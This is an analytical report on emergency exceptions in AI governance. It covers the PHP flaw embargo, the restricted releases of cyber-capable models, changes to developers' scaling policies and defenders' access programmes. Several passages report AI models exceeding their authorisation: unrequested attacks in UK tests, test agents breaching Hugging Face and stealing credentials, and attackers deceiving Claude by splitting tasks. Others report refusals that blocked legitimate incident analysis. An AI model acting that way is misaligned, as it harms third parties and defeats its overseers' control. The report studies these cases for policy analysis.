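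The directive is being revised. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026), part of which responded to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year. Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, a Romanian report based on the Washington Post, described the revision as still under way after talks in Geneva in early September. The duty to notify Congress also covers any successor to the directive, but if the new version requires fewer reviews, the Pentagon will need fewer waivers and Congress will receive fewer notices.

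Some waivers don't require an emergency. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* describes a new policy at the US Department of Homeland Security that lets its chief AI officer waive any of the department's own AI rules, including its bans on certain uses. The officer must consult colleagues and record the reasons, and can't waive legal requirements. This is closer to a general power to change the rules case by case than to an emergency exception.

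### Article 46 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess "high-risk" AI systems, such as some of those used in policing or critical infrastructure, before putting them into use. Article 46 lets a national regulator allow a system into use before the assessment is complete. The regulator must still conclude that the system meets the Act's safety requirements, so the exception relaxes the timing of the assessment more than the safety standard. If another member state or the European Commission objects within 15 days, the Commission consults the country concerned and decides whether the permission was justified.

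Police and civil protection authorities may start using a system in an urgent case, such as a specific and imminent threat to life, and request permission during or after its use. The Act does not cover AI used solely for military or national security purposes, so Article 46 would not govern an army's decision to deploy an autonomous weapon.

The exception will matter little until the duties it relaxes begin. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. Once the rules apply, if a regulator refuses permission for a system that police are already using, the police must stop using it immediately and discard everything it produced. This will not undo an arrest they have already made because of a mistaken face-recognition match.

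## What goes wrong when any one party can act alone?

An emergency exception usually names the person who may use it, but if several parties hold the same capability, each can decide for itself that the emergency has come. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) showed in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that such a group will act too often even if every member wants what is best for everyone. They call this the *unilateralist's curse*.

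Suppose that five governments could each cool the planet with aerosols, and that doing so would be a mistake. Each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it a good idea. The chance that all five hold back is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 41%. With twenty governments it is about 88%. The risk rises even though each government is no more reckless than before, because the most optimistic one decides for all of them. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) compares this to the "winner's curse" at auctions, where the person who values an item most wins it and may therefore pay too much.

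This arithmetic assumes that the governments share the same goal, that any of them can act without the others' help, and that the others can't undo the result. It also assumes that each relies on its own judgement and that their mistakes are independent. The last assumption is often wrong. If all five relied on the same faulty climate model, they would tend to make the same mistake, and the chance that at least one acted could be as low as 10%.

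### When any one party can refuse

The opposite problem arises when an action needs everyone's consent. If the action is right and each of five parties has a 10% chance of opposing it, there is a 41% chance that at least one will block it. With twenty parties, that chance rises to 88%.

The running example can show which problem is worse. Suppose the threat is 25% likely to be real, and five officials each make the quick check described earlier, which is right 90% of the time. Assume their mistakes are independent. As before, using the capability gains 45 units if the threat is real and loses 15 if it isn't.

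| Who decides | Chance of use if the threat is real | Chance of use in a false alarm | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One official | 90% | 10% | 9.0 |
| Any of the five can act | Almost 100% | 41% | 6.6 |
| Any of the five can veto | 59% | Almost 0% | 6.6 |
| Majority of the five | 99% | 1% | 11.1 |

Letting anyone act and letting anyone veto do equally badly here because 25% is the threshold probability, at which the two kinds of mistake cause the same expected harm. If the threat is 50% likely, the veto is worse, with an expected gain of 13.3 units compared with 19.4 when anyone can act. If the threat is 10% likely, letting anyone act produces an expected net loss of 1 unit, so the government would do better to give up the capability. The veto still produces an expected gain of 2.7 units.

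A majority vote beats both rules at all three probabilities, but it takes time. If collecting the votes reduces the capability's effectiveness from 0.6 to below about 0.52, the government would do better to let one official decide immediately.

### Remedies

Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity*, which would discourage people from acting alone. An EA Forum entry lists three ways for a group to avoid the unilateralist's curse. Group members can adopt a procedure for deciding together, talk to each other before acting, or make a habit of deferring to what the others believe or do.

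Someone who can't consult the others can still consider what their inaction implies. In the example, an official who gets a positive result should raise her estimate of the threat from 25% to 75%. If she then learns that one colleague got a negative result, she should go back to 25%, and if all four did, to less than 0.1%. People who reason like this will seldom act alone by mistake, which supports the claim in the forum post *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* that the curse does not afflict all agents. But in an emergency she may not know whether her colleagues have checked and decided against acting or haven't checked yet, and if they haven't checked, their inaction isn't evidence about the threat.

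Conformity can also suppress good ideas. Another post, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record does not clearly support their principle of conformity. This is a strong objection to applying the principle to ordinary inventions, which people can usually abandon if they turn out badly, but a weaker objection to applying it to irreversible actions, such as revealing a secret.

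### Ten weeks of secrecy

The two PHP flaws that OpenAI announced in October 2026 show both problems. According to the Los Angeles Times' *How AI helped expose critical flaws in the code powering most websites* (2026), the PHP Foundation, which supports the programming language, had known about the underlying weakness since at least 2024. Its security team considered several fixes, but each had drawbacks and nobody could see a practical way for attackers to use the weakness, so work stalled. The foundation later called the delay a "structural failure" and blamed the team's decision process and lack of resources. Objections to every fix and the lack of a deadline for choosing one had a similar effect to a veto, though nobody seems to have had a formal one.

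AI made the weakness much more dangerous. On 30 July 2026, at the foundation's request, the Californian security firm Calif began to examine PHP with OpenAI's tools. On 11 August, a Calif researcher found an exploitable flaw, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026). Wiz, a security firm owned by Google, independently found both flaws the same month. If two firms with similar AI tools can find the same flaw within weeks, attackers may soon find it too, so the secret had what Axelrod and Iliev call low persistence.

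PHP's developers led work on a fix, with help from a coalition that included OpenAI, Wiz and the internet company Cloudflare. They agreed to an *embargo*, which meant keeping the flaws secret until everyone could get the fix at 14:00 UTC on 22 October. Some companies received the fix early so they could prepare it for their own users.

Each extra member made the coalition better prepared but also more likely to leak. If 50 organisations each have a 2% chance of revealing a secret, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. The coalition kept its secret for about ten weeks, but it got out 47 hours before the planned release.

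### How the embargo broke

Most of the times below come from the foundation's own account, as reported in Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026). The two Amazon findings come from a statement quoted in Richter's *AI Found Catastrophic Vulnerabilities in PHP, Running on 70% of All Websites* (2026).

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 October | Amazon's decoy servers record an attempt to exploit the flaws |
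| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' catalogue numbers start to spread online |
| 20 October, 19:30 | PHP's developers bring the fix forward by a day, to 14:00 on 21 October |
| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif accidentally publishes a video of a demonstration attack |
| 21 October, about 02:00 | The earliest demonstration attack code that Amazon later found appears |
| 21 October, 07:41 | The security company Chainguard publishes software containing the fix |
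| 21 October, 14:00 | PHP's developers release the fix to everyone |

At least two of these breaches were accidents. One of the people who posted the catalogue numbers was a self-employed consultant who wanted to warn other PHP users. Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic* quotes his apology, which said that his contact had told him there was no embargo, and that her contact had told her the same. Calif deleted its video, but copies had already spread. The unilateralist's curse concerns people who decide to act, and Chainguard's is the only known breach that clearly fits.

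News reports have given Chainguard too much of the blame. Adevărul's *Culisele breșei din limbajul de programare PHP*, based on reporting by Politico, describes the company's early publication as the trigger for the crisis. But according to the foundation, PHP's developers had brought the fix forward twelve hours before Chainguard acted. The foundation strongly criticised Chainguard, so it had no reason to invent a timeline that partly clears the company.

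The government websites that went offline included dozens of services in Britain and Finland, according to KJZZ's *Hacking attempts rise after flaws found in program affecting 70% of websites*, and the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis shut down its public database of economic statistics. Some sites would have closed for repairs on 22 October even if the secret had been kept. But according to the Hindustan Times, the US National Security Agency issued its warning shortly before the fix came out, so anyone who followed the warning immediately had to shut down before they could install the fix.

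### Did Chainguard have enough evidence?

Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, apologised soon afterwards but defended his decision. He told Politico that attackers were already exploiting the flaws and that he had enough evidence to justify breaking the embargo. Others involved disputed this. Lorenc admitted that how much proof such a decision requires is a "grey area".

The foundation objected that attackers could study Chainguard's software to identify the flaws while most PHP users still had no fix. It also accused the company of disregarding weeks of work by many parties. The foundation's executive director, Elizabeth Barron, said she was disappointed but hoped to rebuild trust.

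The two sides may have meant different things by exploitation. Lorenc was probably right that people were trying to attack websites. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, said his company saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the public announcement, a period that began more than three hours before Chainguard published. Barron said on the afternoon of 21 October that there was no evidence of a working attack and that the examples in circulation were incomplete. Both claims can be true, since an attempt can fail. Amazon and Cloudflare released their figures only after Chainguard had acted, so the figures support Lorenc's belief but don't show what he knew at the time.

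The dispute was also about who had the authority to publish early. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* reports that PHP's developers had reserved the right to release the fix early if details became public or if there was evidence of "active exploitation". Lorenc relied on much the same exception, but the right to use it belonged to the developers. He had talked to several other researchers first, which is part of the recommended remedy for the curse, but he told the coalition only after publishing.

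That is the weakest part of his case. The day before, PHP's developers had taken about four and a half hours to respond to the leak and change their schedule. He could have shown them his evidence and asked them to release the fix immediately. That release would have protected far more people than Chainguard could alone. If they had refused or not answered, he would have had a better argument for acting by himself.

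It is harder to say how much harm he did. Researchers at the security start-up Tolmo used AI to build a working attack in less than 24 hours, so a lead of just over six hours could have helped an attacker. But Calif's video and some attack code were already circulating by then. Prince gave only a total for the ten hours before the announcement, so we can't tell from it whether attempts increased after Chainguard published. They did increase after the official release, reaching tens of thousands within 45 minutes, hundreds of thousands within two hours, and millions by that night, but by then everyone could start installing the fix.

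### What damage did the attackers do?

At first, nobody could confirm a successful attack. Germany's cybersecurity agency had seen attempts but no break-ins, and its vice-president thought the flaws might be harder to exploit than expected, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. Cybernews' *PHP's nightmare is far from over* reported that the security firm Sophos also found no evidence of a successful attack. Lee's Bloomberg column, *PHP vulnerabilities*, called the episode the most significant victory so far for defenders in the age of AI.

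Later reports were less reassuring. The security company GreyNoise had counted at least six successful attacks by 29 October (Greig, 2026, *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*). Another company, Dream, reported that hackers had combined the PHP flaws with a separate flaw to take over 25 servers in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Actor Compromises US Government Network Via Chained PHP2Shell* dates those break-ins to 23–24 October, when some experts were still saying they had seen none. Palo Alto Networks, which makes the affected equipment, confirmed the findings.

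Three of the 25 breached servers belonged to an organisation linked to the US government. The hackers stole an account password and a list of users there, according to Tom's Guide's *Hackers breached 25 servers, including U.S. government-linked systems*. Dream suspects a Chinese group, but researchers have not identified the hackers or confirmed that any government was involved. No one has independently confirmed that the hackers kept their access.

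These break-ins happened two or three days after the official fix came out, so they are weak evidence that Chainguard's early release caused damage. The leaks might have given the hackers a head start, but nobody has shown that they did. Amazon's decoys recorded an attempt three days before the first known leak, and Amazon could not tell how that attacker learned of the flaws. Some victims may never learn that they were hacked, because installing the fix does not reveal earlier break-ins.

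Slow patching gave attackers far more time than the broken embargo did. On 19 November, four weeks after the release, more than half of the roughly 50 million exposed servers still lacked the fix, according to figures from the security company Censys cited in Cybernews' *PHP won't let admins catch a break* (2026).

### Who should be able to end an embargo?

Help Net Security's *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (2026) describes a standard process that OpenAI has proposed for flaws like these. The software's maintainers would have the final say on who gets early access. The group would reconsider its schedule if the flaw leaked, if attackers used it, or if delays in fixing it increased the risk to users. OpenAI has asked for advice on how to weigh the benefits of telling more people early against the danger of leaks.

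The process would make it clearer that a company in Chainguard's position should take its evidence to the maintainers. To also settle the argument about proof, the members would have to agree in advance whether a failed attempt counts as an attack and how quickly the maintainers must respond to a reported attack.

Giving maintainers the final say also risks repeating the failure of 2024, when PHP's own team left the problem unresolved for two years. To discourage such delays, Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in other organisations' software, normally publishes the details of a flaw if the maker has not fixed it within 90 days. This is a threat to act alone, but the maker knows about it from the first day and can avoid it by fixing the flaw in time.

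## When should a developer withhold a dangerous AI model?

The coalition that fixed PHP had to keep two flaws secret for about ten weeks. A company whose AI model can find thousands of flaws has a bigger problem, because everyone who uses the model can look for new ones. Withholding the model keeps it from attackers, but also from the people who would repair the software.

### The options between full release and none

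A developer's options range from publishing the model's weights, which it can never take back, to keeping the model for its own staff. Most real decisions fall between these extremes.

| Option | Effect on defenders | Effect on attackers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | They gain time, but have no model to use in it | They get nothing unless they steal the model | The time is wasted if nobody prepares |
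| Restricted access for chosen partners | The partners get a head start | They get nothing unless access leaks | Everyone else has to wait for the partners' fixes |
| General release with safeguards | Everyone can use the model, but it refuses some legitimate work | They can use whatever the safeguards let through | Attackers can pose as defenders |
| Separate version for approved users | Approved users meet fewer refusals | They gain a reason to impersonate or hack an approved user | Checking applicants takes time |

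A developer can combine these options. In a note added to *Project Glasswing* (2026) in October 2026, Anthropic invites security professionals to apply for one of three tiers of access to its most capable models, with looser filters than ordinary customers get. As long as a developer controls the computers that run the model, it can widen or narrow access later, so starting cautiously doesn't rule out a wider release.

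A model withheld from customers can still cause harm, because the company's staff still use it and thieves may try to copy it. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that models have breached other companies during testing, which delaying release would not prevent. To avoid those risks, a developer would have to postpone building the model.

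### "Someone else will release it anyway"

Developers often argue that withholding a model achieves little because rivals will soon have one just as good. The running example shows when this is a reason to release. If defenders could use the model to stop a threatened attack with an effectiveness of 0.6, and attackers would use it to do 15 units of harm, the developer should release it if the threat is more than 25% likely to be real.

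Suppose there is an 80% chance that attackers will get an equivalent model elsewhere. Releasing this one then adds only 3 units of expected harm, and the threshold falls to 3 / 60, or 5%. But if defenders are just as likely to get that other model, releasing this one prevents only 12 units of harm from a real threat instead of 60. The threshold returns to 25% (3 / 12), so the right decision is the same as before, although it makes less difference to the expected harm.

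The argument therefore supports release only if attackers will catch up before defenders do. That is quite possible, because attackers can strip the safeguards from an open model the day it appears, while a hospital may need months to approve a new tool. Even then, the developer could give the model to defenders first and to everyone else later.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic tried this with Claude Mythos Preview. On 7 April 2026, it announced that the model could surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it. It had also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of a machine.

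Anthropic did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. It wanted better safeguards first, and intended to test them on a less dangerous model. In the meantime, through Project Glasswing, it gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Their task was to find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model, which Anthropic thought would happen soon.

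That forecast justifies a head start but also limits how useful it can be. Less than five months later, OpenAI said its GPT-6 Astra had reached the highest level of cyber risk in its safety policy. The two companies measure risk differently, so this gives only a rough idea of how long the lead lasted. In the same period, two security firms using AI independently found the PHP flaws. Even a short lead is useful if defenders can repair their software before it ends.

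### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Six weeks after the launch, Anthropic published first results in a post titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). Its partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software. Mozilla had fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, but Anthropic gave no total for how many the partners had fixed.

The figures are more detailed for open-source software, whose code anyone can read and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic had itself scanned more than 1,000 such projects.

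| High- or critical-severity flaws in open-source software, 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by outside security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Found to be real flaws | 1,587 |
| Found to be real and of high or critical severity | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

The rows don't form a perfect sequence, because some maintainers asked for reports that nobody had checked. Still, maintainers had patched only about one in seven of the serious flaws reported to them. Anthropic gave three explanations for this. Most reports were recent, and the usual deadline before publication is 90 days. Some maintainers may have fixed flaws without announcing it. Many maintainers were also overwhelmed, partly by the number of worthless AI-generated reports, so some asked Anthropic to slow down. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch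 on average.

The first explanation should have mattered less as the summer went on, and the figures from May don't include flaws fixed later. But the third explanation is a problem for any plan to use a head start this way. If maintainers are already working as fast as they can, giving the model to more people looking for flaws will only lengthen the queue. In April, Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Partners could use some of the free usage to write patches, but volunteers still have to check and publish them.

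The queue is also dangerous because it could be stolen. In May, Anthropic had 827 confirmed flaws that it had not yet reported, and thousands of possible flaws that nobody had checked. Anyone who stole that list would have a stock of unpatched flaws that many governments would want. Even a finished patch protects only those who install it, and more than half of exposed servers still lacked the PHP fix after four weeks.

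Companies that repair their own code can move faster. In three weeks, customers of a new Anthropic security tool used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model available to the public, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic did not say how many were serious, so the figure isn't comparable with the 75. Still, it suggests that publicly available models can do a lot of defensive work while a developer withholds its strongest one.

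In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) called Project Glasswing "a fantastic PR move", complained that almost nothing had been patched, and found something suspicious in the data. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws.

His point about the data is well supported. Anthropic had a good reason not to describe unpatched flaws, since attackers would have read the descriptions, but outsiders therefore had to take most of the numbers on trust. His claim about other models is harder to accept because he offered no evidence for it in the post. Anthropic reported that Mozilla found over ten times as many flaws in Firefox with Mythos Preview as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. It also reported that, according to the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of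 the institute's simulated multistep attacks. The Firefox comparison was not a controlled experiment, but both organisations could have objected if Anthropic had misreported their findings.

If Schneier is right, the case for withholding the model is weaker too. Attackers could have found the same flaws with models already on sale, so withholding Mythos Preview would have protected very little.

### The June release and the government's order

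In May Anthropic said that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent severe misuse of such a model. In June it released two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Within days the US government directed it to halt foreign use of both. In *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, published on 13 June, Hendrix (2026) took the episode as evidence that companies need a more stable system of regulation.

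Anthropic had chosen its Glasswing partners for the work they did, but the directive divided users by location. Location is a poor way to separate attackers from defenders in software, because people in many countries maintain the programs that Americans rely on. OpenBSD, for example, is a Canadian project. A ban on foreign use may keep a model from hostile governments, but it can also delay software fixes for American computers.

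The order could work only because Anthropic had not published the models' weights. By October Anthropic was offering a later version, Mythos 5.1, to approved security professionals. Companies that had built their defences around the June models had learned that they could lose access for reasons unrelated to anything they had done.

### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI withheld less of its model and relied more on filters. On 1 September 2026 it said only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities of GPT-6 Astra, according to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Two days later it began releasing a version that refuses advanced cyber requests. Selected organisations got access first, and paying customers were due to follow within days.

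Releasing a model widely with filters lets many more people use it for medicine, research or ordinary programming, but the filters have to work from the first day against everyone who tries to get round them. Anthropic's narrower release of Mythos Preview depended more on choosing and supervising about 50 organisations, yet members of a Discord group still gained access on the first day.

Filters and vetting are meant to stop people from misusing a model, but a model may also do harm that its user never asked for. The UK's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Astra with its cyber filters switched off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of simulated runs. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3%.

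That makes a separate version for approved users less safe than it sounds. Even if the people who get the version with fewer filters are honest, the model could still attack someone on their behalf. OpenAI had a similar problem with its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. It shelved the release after the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

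The two Astra decisions are consistent. If the main danger is that someone will misuse the model, a developer can remove most of that danger by choosing who can use it. If the danger comes from the model itself, choosing users reduces accidents only because fewer people use it, so the case for withholding the model from everyone is much stronger.

### What Anthropic dropped in February 2026

Developers have written policies meant to settle some of these questions in advance. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's safety procedures could not keep up. Anthropic removed that commitment on 24 February 2026.

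Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic also dropped its promise to secure future models well enough to stop states from stealing them, and now only recommends such security to the whole industry. It no longer promises that, once a model can do the work of a junior AI researcher, it will explain in detail how it has reduced the risks to an acceptable level. It kept all its existing safeguards and promised new reports on the overall risk from its models.

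The old promise was never as firm as many people thought. From the start, Anthropic had allowed itself to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version of the policy greatly widened this exception, letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of its danger thresholds without equivalent protection. As Williams and Freund put it, Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards and relax them if rivals were lax, but now starts from weaker ones and adds to them if rivals are strict or far behind.

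Anthropic (2026) said when it announced the change that it had become hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that a single company might be unable to implement the strictest safeguards. Firstpost quotes a statement in which the company also cited "heightened competition".

### What the current clauses promise

Anthropic's latest promises about competitors are in an appendix to the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July. They apply only if Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, which roughly means one that could replace or dramatically speed up the work of large teams of top researchers.

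| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| No rival will soon have such a model | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" |
| Every rival with such a model can show that it has contained the risk | Delay until Anthropic's own protection is at least as good |
| Some rival is close and poorly protected | No promise to delay |

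The third row is not in the appendix, but it follows from the other two. It describes the situation Anthropic gives as its reason for changing the policy, which is probably also the most likely. Anthropic separately promises to make a significant effort to match a rival's better safeguard if it can do so at similar cost, though it would not necessarily delay a model in the meantime. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

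These rules would not have required Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview, the best-known model it has held back. The policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, so the company made that decision on its own judgement.

The appendix may matter more now that Anthropic has said it met its threshold for automating AI research. The company said this in a filing of 10 November, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), and based it on what it expected from future models. In its report on Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, it said that this model probably fell short. Anthropic now has to judge whether it has a significant lead, and it admits that it will often lack the information to be sure.

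Other developers have similar clauses. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 said that the company might lower its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to conclude that lowering them did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it promised to announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. This wording may change, since Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 said that the company's adoption of the measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

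### Do these clauses weaken everyone's restraint?

The case for the clauses rests on the combined risk that all developers pose to the public. If a careful company stops while a careless one continues, the world soon has an equally capable model with worse safeguards. The careful company also loses the money, staff and advanced models it needs for safety research. Anthropic argues that the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace of development.

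Williams and Freund also argue that if Anthropic had left its promise to pause in place and then used the exception, it would have had a reason to claim its model added little risk, even if that was false. They disliked the revision at first but came to prefer an open admission to a promise the company would probably break.

Every developer can reason that its own release would add little harm. Suppose five companies have models with weak safeguards, and any one of the models would do 15 units of harm if it were the only such model available. After the first release, each further release adds only 1 unit because attackers already have most of what they want, so the five releases do 19 units of harm in total. The four later companies can each say truthfully that they made little difference, and the first can say the same if it expected another company to go first. Each company would then accept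 responsibility for at most 1 unit.

This is close to Schelling's reciprocal fear of surprise attack, with a release in place of a strike. How easily it can happen depends on the details of the clause. A company that may relax its safeguards because a rival is *about* to pass a threshold can act on a mistaken forecast, and its own release may then make the rival's forecast come true. OpenAI's 2025 clause reduces this risk by requiring that the rival has actually released a model. It also promises to keep OpenAI's safeguards stronger than the rival's. Two companies that both kept this promise could not keep lowering their safeguards in response to each other, though both could still lower them to just above the level of a third company that had promised nothing.

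Anthropic's own account of its influence strengthens the criticism. The company says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its first one. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "Race to the Top", in which rivals copy good practices because employees and customers want them. As Anthropic's chief executive, he has an interest in this account, and his main evidence is what he has seen in recruitment. But rivals that copy Anthropic's restraint can also copy its exceptions, which is one of the dangers that Williams and Freund describe. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that a safety-minded company competing at the frontier also encourages its rivals to race.

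### Holding back without a rule

On 30 November 2026, nine months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, Amodei announced that the company would hold off on the general release of new advanced models. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that it also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved more than 100 technical staff to work such as alignment (making a model's behaviour fit human values). Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the pause. He wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment.

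Starting training later also postpones the risks that a model poses inside the company, which delaying its release does not do. But six weeks is short, and the delay will help only if the security work is finished by then.

Anthropic's pause counts against the claim that competition makes restraint impossible. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company's shares jumped on the news, so investors did not seem to expect a ruinous loss. But a single day's share price is weak evidence, and investors might have reacted differently to a year-long pause.

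It is less clear what the pause shows about Anthropic. Amodei has cited the delay of Mythos as an example of a choice that cost the company money. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi accepts that such choices were costly but thinks other pressures forced some of them. The November pause came less than two weeks after a public statement about the dangers of Anthropic's work. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) says the statement has more than 1,000 signatories. Whatever its motive, a company that pauses voluntarily can resume when it chooses, and outsiders have no agreed standard for objecting. In April, Anthropic (2026) stressed that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, which is a weaker assurance than a duty to pause.

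Amodei now wants the law to require risk assessments, outside testing and limits on how fast AI can improve itself. A law that bound every American developer would remove much of their reason for competitor clauses against each other, but it would not bind developers abroad. Amodei rejects a complete halt partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. A government that adopted his proposals would therefore still have to decide how far to relax them if a foreign rival moved ahead.

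## Who should get access to a restricted AI model in an emergency?

A developer that withholds or filters a model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview and OpenAI with Astra, still has to respond to requests for access from people under attack. These requests rarely prove who sent them. Someone who asks how malware gets into a server could be the server's owner or its attacker. As CTech points out, the difference often lies in who is asking, which system they control and what authority they have. A filter based mainly on the text of the request lacks that information.

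Asking callers why they need access doesn't help much, because attackers can give a convincing reason, as the hackers who deceived Claude in 2025 did. According to UNIAN's *Розробники чат-бота Claude заявили про першу у світі кібератаку за допомогою ШІ*, they also split their operation into small tasks to hide its full scope from the model. With a week to spare, a company could confirm whether a caller was genuine by contacting the victim's head office, but in an emergency the attackers could spend that week copying the victim's files.

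### Refusals at Hugging Face and OpenCode

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI later disclosed that the agents were its own, running in a test. Hugging Face says they got in through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and spread through several internal systems over a weekend. They left a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face's staff wanted to use AI models to work out from the log which credentials the agents had touched and which of their actions were decoys. This meant submitting many real attack commands, which the filters on commercial models blocked. Fortune (2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work" according to Hugging Face.

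Hugging Face's staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on their own computers. They finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days, so the refusals may have done little lasting damage. But Hugging Face is an AI company with its own hardware and experts, and many victims have neither. CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* reports that OpenAI then brought Hugging Face into its trusted access programme. OpenAI announced this on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face had made the break-in public.

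Hugging Face advised other defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack, and said it was not arguing against safeguards. Its co-founder Clement Delangue called for "more powerful models without restrictions" for all defenders. The case supports the company's advice more than Delangue's proposal. The filters obstructed one investigation, but the staff found a substitute model, and the case doesn't show how many attacks the same filters prevented.

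In October, intruders entered an old system that OpenCode was shutting down. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* reports that the breach affected 1.4% of the users of OpenCode's Console service. These users had stored keys there that let software use other companies' models and bill the key's owner. Infobae reports that the models refused to help OpenCode's staff analyse the malicious code, and that the staff solved this by gaining access to OpenAI's Daybreak programme. According to Mint, OpenCode had applied before the attack and happened to be accepted during it.

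### Approval before the emergency

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two tiers of models with fewer restrictions for approved defenders. Daybreak Blue offers general models with some of their filters removed, for work such as analysing malware and responding to break-ins. Daybreak Red offers models trained specially for cybersecurity, including finding new flaws and building working attacks to test them. OpenAI checks users' identities, monitors what they do and makes them sign legal statements about their purpose. Since 1 September 2026 it has also required individual users to have a hardware security key, a physical device that makes an account harder to steal.

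Red access would help an attacker far more than Blue access. OpenAI tested its models on advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or combining flaws into a working attack. The ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them, the same model with Blue access completed 2%, and the specialised model in Red completed 95%. An impostor with Blue access would therefore get little help with these tasks, though an explanation of how a piece of malware works could still help him improve it.

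Hugging Face and OpenCode both wanted to study an attack, which is the kind of work Blue covers. The threshold rule's cost of use, K, should be much lower for Blue than for Red, so OpenAI can approve Blue applicants on weaker evidence. However, the figures come from OpenAI's own test, which outsiders would need to repeat before relying on them.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* reports 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces. OpenAI says NATO's communications agency uses Daybreak to protect allied networks, and Ukraine's digital ministry uses it to protect civilian infrastructure. It also says Poland's cyber response team used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in router software. The manufacturer fixed the flaws, and the team confirmed that the fixes stopped attacks it had observed. OpenAI chose these examples of successful use, and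 they don't show how often it approves the wrong people or how long applicants wait.

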